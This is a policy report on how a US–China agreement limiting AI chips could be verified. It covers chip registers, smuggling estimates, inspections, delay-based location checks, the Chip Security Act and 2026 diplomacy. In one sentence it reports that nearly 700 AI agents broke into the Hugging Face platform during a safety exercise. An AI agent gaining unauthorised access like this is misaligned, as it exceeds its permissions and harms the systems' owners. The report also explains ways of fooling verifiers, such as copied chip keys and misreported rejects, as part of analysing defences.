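# Verifying a US–China agreement on AI hardware: inspections and the doubts about self-inspection

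## What an AI hardware agreement would limit, and where US–China talks stand

An AI hardware agreement would be an arms-control agreement under which governments limit, register or monitor the specialised chips needed to build advanced AI, and check each other's compliance. The proposals centre on the United States and China, where most of the most capable ("frontier") models are developed. No such agreement exists as of early December 2026, though researchers have published several designs, including a full treaty text. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI risks, which has so far produced no public commitment on chips.

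Such limits are easier to write than to check. Verification is how each government gets evidence that the other is keeping the agreement. One option is self-inspection, in which a government could inspect the companies under its own jurisdiction and pass the results to its rival. This is the least intrusive arrangement, but also the one a rival has most reason to doubt, since the inspector and the inspected company may want the same thing. How much that doubt matters depends on what the agreement limits.

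### Chips, training and compute

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training or running large AI models. It performs a very large number of multiplications and additions at once, and these operations make up nearly all of a neural network's computation. AI chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100. Huawei's Ascend series is a Chinese alternative.

A neural network's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more, and a training program sets them automatically. It feeds the network a batch of data, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and goes on to the next batch. The chips that share this work have to exchange results continually, so developers usually put them in one data center, with fast links between them and enough power and cooling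 for thousands of processors.

Inference is the use of a trained model to answer questions, which leaves its weights unchanged. One answer takes a minute fraction of the computation that training took, although a company with many users may keep a great many chips busy with inference. The same chips can do both jobs, so an inspector who has counted the chips in a building does not yet know whether they are being used for training or inference. An agreement that bans large training runs but allows inference therefore needs some way to tell the two apart. Post-training makes this harder because it is additional training of a model that already exists, for example to make it better at programming.

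The unit of compute, the amount of calculation, is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. A total in FLOP gives the size of a job, and FLOP per second gives the speed of a chip. The two together give the time that a training run takes:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip)

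Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). An H100 chip performs at most 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at full speed a single H100 would need about 96 years to train the model, and 2,000 would need under three weeks. Real chips run well below full speed, so the actual times are longer, perhaps double. A developer who wants a large model this year therefore needs thousands of chips.

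Because chips differ, the proposals convert them into H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues define the unit by the speed just given and by that speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers the chip handles. The second measure prevents a chip from appearing twice as powerful just because it uses shorter, less precise numbers. They close the same loophole for training runs by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher.

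### Why the proposals start from hardware

Compute has tracked AI capability well enough to serve as a proxy for it, and the developer, at least, knows the amount of compute in advance. A government worried about dangerous AI would presumably prefer to limit capability directly. Scher and colleagues would too, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it exists.

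Chips are also easier to control than algorithms or model weights, which anyone can copy easily. They are physical, expensive and specialised, and frontier development takes thousands of them, housed in buildings that use conspicuous amounts of electricity. They also come from few factories, chiefly those of the Taiwanese company TSMC, the leading manufacturer of AI chips, so inspectors could start counting chips where they are made. But this makes Taiwan's position awkward, because Beijing would be unlikely to sign a treaty with Taiwan as a party. Scher and colleagues suggest following a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States.

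Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability because the relationship between them changes over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that rate held, a run of 10²² FLOP would after a little over four years yield what now takes 10²⁴, because 3 to the power 4.2 is about 100. The requirement can also fall suddenly. The transformer, the network architecture behind current language models, may by itself have cut it about sevenfold. A fixed FLOP threshold would therefore permit increasingly capable models, and the parties would have to keep lowering it, keep new methods from appearing, or accept the rise in capability.

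### What three designs ask of the parties

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation whose staff believe that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at every cognitive task) would probably cause human extinction if built with present methods. Their November 2025 draft agreement would therefore halt the advance of general AI capabilities, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing models. Its main provisions limit training. The table shows these limits and how long 16 H100s running at full speed would take to reach them.

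| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | Up to about one week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | One week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | More than two years |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP, including any further training of models older than the agreement | Prohibited | More than about ten weeks |

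The draft agreement requires every "covered chip cluster", a set of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, to be in a facility that the government has declared and opened to monitoring. Sets within that limit may stay where they are. Chips count together if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work on a common job. Two standard servers with eight H100s each could therefore stay in an ordinary office building without monitoring, but adding a third would make them a covered cluster. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Training a prohibited model within the cap would take at least two years, and about four at realistic speeds.

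The cap is less effective against somebody who ignores it. About 390 H100s at full speed, or about 780 at half speed, could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in thirty days. That is a small installation by industry standards, so a limit as strict as the MIRI draft's makes the search for covert sites demanding.

Each party would have 120 days to locate its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. It would have to renew the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and approval from a Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's permanent staff. A broken chip would count as a working one until that body had certified its destruction. Before a training run in the middle band, the developer's government would provide an estimate of the FLOP and access to the code and data.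 The run could begin only after American and Chinese inspectors, physically present at the site, had approved it in writing.

Computing power becomes a less reliable proxy for capability as algorithms improve, so the draft also restricts research. Training runs in the middle band could use only techniques on an approved list, and the parties would prohibit work on more efficient algorithms for general AI. Scher and colleagues concede that such a ban is controversial and "normally a bad idea", but argue that limiting chips alone would still allow AI to become more capable through better algorithms. The research restrictions are probably the hardest part of the draft to verify, since research needs far less equipment than training does. The parties would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to monitor people with the relevant skills, whose number Scher and colleagues estimate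 in the thousands or tens of thousands.

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would direct all this by consensus, and either member could veto the technical staff. The council would also approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of suspected sites. As that article is written, either government could block a challenge inspection on its own territory. But the draft leaves both governments free to run their own verification in parallel, including intelligence gathering, and Scher and colleagues evidently rely on that freedom a good deal.

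*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes a different view of what the pause is for. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four colleagues wrote it. In its "Plan A", the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and development then continues slowly and in the open until superintelligence arrives in 2040. All AI research becomes public, including the algorithmic research that the MIRI draft would restrict, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The scenario's argument is that governments can judge the danger and enforce common guardrails if they can see what every laboratory is doing. The parties also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", a term adapted from the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction, with computing capacity in place of cities. *AI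 2040* recommends Plan A and does not predict that events will follow it, but it does offer the consequences it depicts as predictions. Whether the two governments would find the bargain acceptable depends largely on what follows a violation.

Mark Daley, writing in War on the Rocks in August 2026, considers a much weaker agreement with no cap. Developers would have to declare in advance any training run above a specified amount of compute on covered chips, and allow it to be monitored. Only large runs that a developer failed to declare or kept from the monitors would be prohibited. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly controlled secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access to sites where it found discrepancies.

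This would let each party learn of the other's large projects early enough to respond, while continuing its own. In Daley's account, such a bargain makes sense if both governments expect a small lead to be temporary, because advance notice spares them an emergency response to a surprise. If a lead in frontier AI could become permanent, the government that is ahead would lose by giving notice and has no reason to join. Daley assumes the first case for his argument but does not claim to have shown it.

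These different aims change how much harm a failed inspection would do. Under Daley's terms, if inspectors discover a hidden run late, the other party loses some months of warning. The MIRI draft rests on the premise that a single superintelligence anywhere endangers everyone, so one hidden run could defeat the agreement's purpose. Uncertainty that is tolerable under Daley's terms may therefore be unacceptable under the MIRI draft, even if the inspectors, instruments and data centers are the same.

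### Verification and enforcement

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar dispute over how much uncertainty to accept when they negotiated a nuclear test ban. War on the Rocks recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to support a complete ban, and the United States asked for seven. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to check the doubtful cases, but each inspection was also an opportunity to spy. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only category that needed intrusive checks.

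Verification only provides evidence about whether the parties are complying, while enforcement is how they act on that evidence. Either can fail without the other. If a government openly announced a prohibited training run, the violation would already be known, and inspections could not stop it. Scher and colleagues say their methods for detecting covert violations do nothing against overt ones, for which they propose diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, and, as a last resort, action to disrupt the project.

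The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues keeps existing chips in monitored facilities, because people want to go on using current AI. A government that left the agreement would therefore already own what it needed for a large training run, and the others might have little time to react. If the parties instead destroyed the chips and the factories, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter interval to get a deal that governments might sign, and they hope that strong verification and the political will to act on its findings will make up for it.

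### The official talks in 2026

Washington and Beijing are not discussing any of these designs. By December 2026, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping had met three times that year, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The arrangements on AI date from the Washington meeting. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that the two governments had just held an AI dialogue. They then formalized such exchanges at the summit.

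*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews staff, 2026) reproduces the relevant passages of both governments' statements, which are nearly identical. The two countries establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agree on a channel for communication about AI incidents. Another exchange is due by November in the American version and in November in the Chinese one. The White House text uses "super intelligence" or "SI", Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence, where the Chinese text uses "AI". Neither passage contains a limit on chips, a duty to register them or a right of inspection. CBS News' detailed account of the summit, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, doesn't mention any such provisions either.

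Trump's own remarks that weekend made any such thing seem less likely. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by a year or more. He added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He was speaking about AI cooperation in general, but the remark applies directly to inspections, which require each country to open up to the other. It is close to the case that Daley excludes by assumption, in which the leading country sees nothing to gain from being watched.

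The incident channel is more modest. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* collected several analysts' views on it. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. In a recent example, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Triolo noted that each government would first need a domestic rule requiring its companies to report serious incidents. The channel therefore relies on self-reporting, by companies to their governments and by each government to the other, and nobody checks either. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

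On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round of talks to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements still left open who would staff the incident channel and what would happen after an alert.

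Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In the Chinese account, given in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain always under human control. Bessent made a more specific claim for the American side. He told the broadcaster CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contains this understanding. It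 is also absent from the commitments in the joint declaration that the United States, Russia and China issued on the same day, which STL.News' *Trump Reveals China Summit Results and AI Plans* (2026) lists as United Nations reform, energy supply, international legal jurisdiction and nuclear security.

On 20 November, Trump announced at the White House that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, a change of tone from the APEC summit days earlier, where he had said he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. At the same briefing he discussed chips as a matter of trade, saying he wanted China to have only older ones. Four days before the briefing, his Commerce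 Department had tightened the rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including access by remote rental, and Beijing had objected. American policy is thus still to restrict Chinese AI hardware unilaterally, which requires no Chinese consent and gives China no view of American data centers in return.

Neither government appears to have published an account of a November session of the dialogue. The next occasion for talks is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi will attend and that the two will meet there, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

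## Counting the chips and keeping track of them

Inspectors can monitor only the chips they know about, whether an agreement prohibits large training runs or only requires notice of them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend locating every AI chip once, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and keeping it under observation from then on. They expect this to work better than searching for secret data centers, which may be hard to detect. As distributed training methods improve, developers could also train a model across many small sites instead of one large one.

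Inspectors would have to close a balance:

chips made − chips destroyed − chips found = chips missing

For a single country, they would also add imports and subtract exports. Nuclear inspectors keep a similar account of plutonium and enriched uranium, and call the remainder "material unaccounted for". They can measure powders and liquids only approximately, so the remainder is seldom zero. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so a perfect account of them would leave a remainder of zero.

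A real count of chips probably would not balance. Suppose that factories have made 10 million chips, and that inspectors have certified the destruction of 400,000 and found 9.5 million. The missing 100,000 might be broken chips that somebody threw away without a certificate, or they might be running at a covert site. Inspectors could not tell which from the totals alone. A false production figure does more damage. If the factories report 9.9 million chips instead of 10 million, the same inspections appear to account for every chip, and nobody has a reason to look further.

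### The opening declaration

Each government would first declare the chips on its territory, as in the 120-day register of the MIRI draft. A few companies could supply most of the American entries. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The other owners include smaller cloud companies, universities and ordinary businesses, and a government may not know who all of them are.

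Declarations by two governments would also leave out chips in third countries. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Nearly a fifth is elsewhere, and Chinese companies rent part of it. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that remote access supplied roughly a fifth of China's compute in November 2026. The declarations would cover chips in third countries only if the host countries joined or the agreement required companies to report what they rent abroad.

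The rival government can compare a declaration with sales records before sending inspectors. Public estimates suggest how precise this check can be without access to company books. For its *AI Chip Sales* database, Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales by dividing the company's quarterly AI hardware revenue among its chip models, then dividing each model's share by an estimated price. It compares the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million processors of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation through October 2025. Nvidia is the easiest manufacturer to estimate because it discloses the most. Across all the manufacturers in the database, the top of most estimated ranges is still about twice the bottom.

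Inspectors with the actual invoices would do much better than this. But an invoice identifies only the first buyer, and inspectors would still rely on the manufacturer to report its count honestly.

### Factory output on both sides

TSMC makes the chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design, so each chip appears in the records of TSMC, the designer and the buyer. Keeping a chip out of those records would require all three to agree to falsify them, and TSMC is outside American jurisdiction.

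Huawei designs the Ascend chips, and the partly state-owned manufacturer SMIC produces most of them in China for Chinese customers, so one government controls all the records of this production. Outsiders know little about the quantities. Epoch AI's production data for early 2024 put output of the Ascend 910C at 12,500 chips a quarter, with a range from 6,250 to 25,000, but Epoch AI warned against taking the range too literally. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reports a more recent figure from a leaked transcript of a meeting between DeepSeek's founder and investors, in which he put Huawei's total capacity in 2026 at roughly 750,000 chips. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine.

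Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei's output in 2026 will be less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in compute. But if the figure of 750,000 chips is about right, a report that understated it by 15% would still omit more than 110,000 chips in one year.

A factory prints many chips on one silicon wafer and discards those that don't work, so it could hide working chips by reporting them as rejects. A standard wafer holds roughly sixty chips the size of an H100. If 80% of them work, 10,000 wafers yield 480,000 good chips, and if 60% work, 360,000. An inspector who counts wafers but relies on the factory's figure for the proportion that works could therefore miss 120,000 chips. To prevent this, inspectors would need to see the test results and watch the factory destroy the rejects. They could also count at the packaging plant, where each processor is joined to several stacks of high-speed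 memory. The amount of memory going in should be consistent with the number of finished chips coming out.

China would presumably want the same access in return, since the US has most of the world's AI compute and China can see TSMC's orders no better than the US can see SMIC's. Both manufacturers would resist, because the proportion of their chips that work is among their most closely guarded figures. Even full access wouldn't establish who ends up with the chips. Until November 2026, American rules let manufacturers use self-certification to clear advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence. ChinaTalk reports that the Commerce Department has now closed that route.

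### How many chips exist, and how many are off the books

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) put the world stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch compares chips by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic and the MIRI draft uses 16-bit, but this usually makes little difference to the ratios. Cuofano's *The State of AI Compute* (2026) gives 21.3 million for the end of 2025. The stock must be considerably larger by now, because the capacity sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If the total has grown at the same pace, it will pass 50 million around the end of 2026, though this is an extrapolation rather than a count.

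Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, excluding smuggled chips. Adding Epoch's central estimate of smuggling brings the total to about 1.8 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the total at about 2.8 million in April 2026, but more than a third of that was chips that Chinese companies used remotely in other countries. Without those chips, ChinaTalk's figure falls below 1.9 million. The two estimates agree fairly well on the hardware inside China, although ChinaTalk says that nobody can know a tight range.

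Smuggling accounts for much of the uncertainty. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but intermediaries have evaded the restrictions. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all the compute in China.

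Epoch estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say were smuggled, and scales that number up for undetected cases to get about 530,000. Its central assumption is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, but Epoch considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The second multiplies the number of dealers in the Chinese grey market by the number of chips each sells, and gives about 700,000.

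The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) published a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch's figure for the same year is close, but Epoch took its assumptions about dealers largely from the CNAS model, so the match is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be. An earlier ChinaTalk estimate also started from the CNAS model.

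Customs records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Inspectors could compare the records of any pair of countries this way, but the comparison measures only the value of trade and cannot identify individual chips. Searches for individual chips find far fewer. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese procurement records, bought by universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026.

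A Chinese company with smuggled chips has a reason to leave them out of a declaration. Selling them isn't illegal in China, but declaring them could expose the supplier to American prosecutors and cut off further deliveries. An amnesty for chips declared in the first few months would probably make the count more accurate, but the US government would have to accept that the smugglers had succeeded, which it might find hard to do in public.

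Older chips are harder to account for because some may have failed or been retired. Nvidia sold around 900,000 A100s, the predecessor of the H100, in 2022 and 2023, according to Epoch AI's central estimates. Together they amount to about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI thinks many chips of this age are probably still in service, but its sales database does not track retirements, so it cannot show how many have failed. If inspectors could account for only half of the A100s, about 140,000 H100-equivalents would be missing even if neither side had cheated. The parties could agree to write off a model after a certain age, but that would also exempt any working A100s at a covert site.

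### Inspection on the spot

Inspectors would compare the chips at a declared site with the register. Scher and Thiergart point out that this needs no new technology. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras as soon as the governments let them in.

The likely fraud at a declared site is to claim chips that are no longer there, because the operator has moved them somewhere inspectors don't go. Inspectors don't have to open every server to catch this. If a fraction p of the entries in the register is false and inspectors check k entries at random, the chance that they find at least one false entry is

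1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a data center declares 100,000 chips but has replaced 1,000 of them with dummies. Inspectors who check 300 chips at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy. If the operator has replaced only 100, they need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. Anyone can copy a serial number on a label, so inspectors would also have each sampled chip report its identity electronically or run a short test calculation. Sampling from the register cannot find chips that the operator never declared.

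An operator with two sites could also show inspectors the same chips twice by moving them between visits. Unique serial numbers make this harder, particularly if teams inspect both sites on the same day. Between visits, the inspectors would rely on seals and cameras. A seal is a numbered tag or wire loop fastened across a server cabinet so that nobody can open the cabinet without leaving a mark. Cameras at the doors and loading bays would record equipment going in or out.

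All this takes staff. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, considers on-site inspection effective but so costly that US export-control authorities should reserve it for high-risk cases. A video tour, in which an auditor tells the operator where to point the camera, is cheaper but easier to fake, and Avellar notes that an operator could generate the video with AI. Footage from cameras that the inspectors install and maintain would be harder to fake, though the host government would still control the power supply and the data line.

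### Resale, repair and destruction

An inspection confirms where a chip is only on the day of the visit, so the count begins to go out of date as soon as the inspectors leave. When an owner sells a chip, the register must record the new owner and location, and inspectors have to confirm that the chip arrived. Export controls have often failed at this step. One order of 2,400 chips, worth $120 million, was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff, but Epoch AI still includes it in its list of smuggling cases. Reporters have also alleged that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, imported more chips than it could show.

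Chips also travel before they reach their first owner. Most of Nvidia's chips come from TSMC's plants in Taiwan, but they may then go through several rounds of testing, possibly in different places, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Some chips in the C4ADS data went from Taiwan to Vietnam, which has testing facilities, so the trip may have been innocent. Some of these shipments continued to Hong Kong. The customs entries for some valuable shipments listed no weight or freight cost. A register would therefore have to start at the factory and cover every leg of the journey.

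Repairs also give a dishonest operator a chance to divert chips. A technician who replaces a faulty chip breaks the seal and installs a chip with a different serial number, so the operator could report a working chip as faulty and keep it. The MIRI draft counts a broken chip until its destruction is certified. This guards against diversion if the agreement's staff read the chip's identity before it goes into the crusher, since the operator could otherwise destroy a decoy.

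The two governments already have parallel records for one product, Nvidia's H200 chip. The United States requires every H200 bound for China to pass through US territory for inspection by a third party. China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, approves each purchase separately. Comparing the two lists would be an inexpensive way to test a joint register. It would be a small test, though, because ByteDance and Tencent had each received only about 10,000 of these chips on the mainland by the summer of 2026, and Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s.

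### How much a gap matters

The formula for training time given earlier shows how serious a shortfall would be. Take a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly an H100, and assume that training uses 50% of its speed. Sixteen such chips, the number that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, would then need about 1,980 years for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) = 6.25 × 10¹⁰ seconds

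If inspectors have accounted for 99% of an illustrative stock of 10 million chips, the missing 100,000 could finish the same run in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. The table also includes other shortfalls and a smaller run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft.

| Missing chips | Share of 10 million | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.00016% | 4 years | 1,980 years |
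| 260 | 0.0026% | 89 days | 122 years |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 2.3 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 1% | 5.6 hours | 116 days |
| 660,000 | 6.6% | 51 minutes | 18 days |

Counting chips works much better for enforcing a lenient limit than a strict one. If the limit is around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the count misses only 0.1% of chips, a violator would need years to exceed the limit with the missing chips. If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, a violator could exceed it with 260 missing chips between one quarterly register and the next, and no inventory of 10 million chips is likely to be that exact. An agreement as strict as the MIRI draft would therefore have to rely mainly on other evidence to detect small covert clusters.

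The calculation assumes that one violator has all the missing chips and can make them work together. Grey-market dealers in China typically sell a few hundred at a time, so most smuggled chips are probably scattered among many owners. Chips in different cities also exchange results slowly, so a training run spread across them would use much less than 50% of their speed. These obstacles would hinder a company more than a government, which could requisition the chips and put them in one building, but its power use would make that building conspicuous. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and by Epoch AI's rule of thumb a data center uses about twice as much power as its chips, so a building with 100,000 H100s would need around 140 megawatts.

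Better algorithms help the violator. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, then a year later the 116-day run would take about 39 days. A shortfall that was tolerable when the parties signed might soon be too large.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Inspectors could follow chips more cheaply if each chip could prove where it was. In the method that has attracted most attention, a trusted server sends a random number to the chip. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures the time. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time sets an upper limit on the distance:

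distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond in empty space and about 200 in glass fibre. A cautious verifier would use the higher speed, because a radio link can be faster than a cable. Each millisecond of round-trip time then allows for up to 150 kilometres between the chip and the server. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 kilometres away, so it cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. If the answer takes 20 milliseconds, the limit is 3,000 kilometres, and the chip may be in China or in Singapore on a slow network. The test can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away, so a verifier needs several servers in different places to locate it more precisely.

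Even in good conditions, the method can only place a chip in a region, not in a particular building. Hong Kong borders the mainland city of Shenzhen, and an ordinary network delay of a fraction of a millisecond is enough to obscure which side of the border a chip is on. Inside China, the test could confirm that a chip was still somewhere around Beijing, but it couldn't distinguish the declared data center from a warehouse across town.

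The secret key is the main technical weakness. Scher and Thiergart explain that someone who extracts it can fake the chip's location. A small computer near the server could hold the copied key and answer on time while the chip was thousands of kilometres away. Extracting keys from well-protected hardware is difficult, but a state could have the resources to try. Scher and Thiergart expect remote location checks to need better chip security than exists today.

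A chip that is switched off doesn't respond. Avellar notes that the method reveals little during shipping and storage, when smugglers tend to divert chips. A chip that doesn't respond could be faulty, stored in a warehouse or running at a covert site without an internet connection. Avellar suggests using delay measurements to detect anomalies first, then following up with a video tour or a visit. An agreement would also need a rule on how long a registered chip may go without responding before its owner has to present it.

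The two governments would also have to trust the hardware. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and state media called the chip unsafe. Software that reports a chip's location to an American server would do little to calm those suspicions. Washington would have the same difficulty trusting a key that Huawei had installed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of verification features inside chips, and notes that insecure chips may need replacing.

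### The Chip Security Act

American legislators have proposed location checks for a narrower purpose, enforcing export controls. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a security mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad, so that the Commerce Department can learn whether someone has diverted them to China or another country of concern. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

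The committee's version of the Chip Security Act did not make location tracking compulsory, although news reports often say the bill does. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text, which would accept periodic on-site audits instead of signals from the chip. The Commerce Department would choose among the options and have up to a year to impose them. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, and that owners could move chips out before an audit they expected. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but the department could require surprise visits in its regulations.

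In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives privately said the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia lent Foster's account some support on 30 November, when it announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for American government audits.

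By 4 December the bill was close to passing. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, cites unnamed sources who said congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The version Eastland describes requires either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the choice between them apparently remains.

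If the bill passes, the United States would gain practical experience with some of the tools a treaty needs, and a partial register of American chips abroad. The register would omit the chips inside the United States, which make up most of the world's stock, and everything Huawei produces. The committee's text also covers chips only when someone exports or transfers them, so it seems to exempt chips already abroad that stay with their owner. The information would go to the Commerce Department, which has no duty to share it with Beijing.

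## Checking what the chips in a declared data center are used for

An inspector who has counted the chips in a declared data center cannot see what they are computing, because a rack training a prohibited model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. The inspector cannot rely on the operator's screens either, since the operator controls what they show. The inspector needs evidence about the calculations themselves, but the operator wants to reveal as little as possible because the same machines hold its model weights and its customers' data.

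Baker and colleagues separate two questions for inspectors: whether the declared jobs ran as the operator says, and whether the chips did anything else. Showing that the chips did nothing else is usually harder, because it requires evidence that something did not happen. The remedies range from cutting the power to recalculating samples of the operator's work.

### Switching chips off

After watching technicians disconnect the racks, inspectors could seal the cables and install a camera and a power meter. Ten thousand H100s at full load draw about 14 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. If an operator secretly restarted 1% of them, consumption would rise by about 140 kilowatts, which a meter in an otherwise idle hall would easily register. The inspectors would learn nothing about the operator's models or customers, because the chips would be off.

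The owner, however, loses the use of expensive hardware. A government might accept that for some of its chips or for a few months, but probably not for every data center in the country. Under the MIRI draft, many of the declared chips need to stay on so that people can keep using existing models.

### Limiting the connections between chips

An agreement could let chips keep running if they were unable to work together on a large training run. Scher and Thiergart find one version especially promising, in which a group of, for example, 128 chips would have fast links among themselves but only a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text answers but not the data that groups exchange during training.

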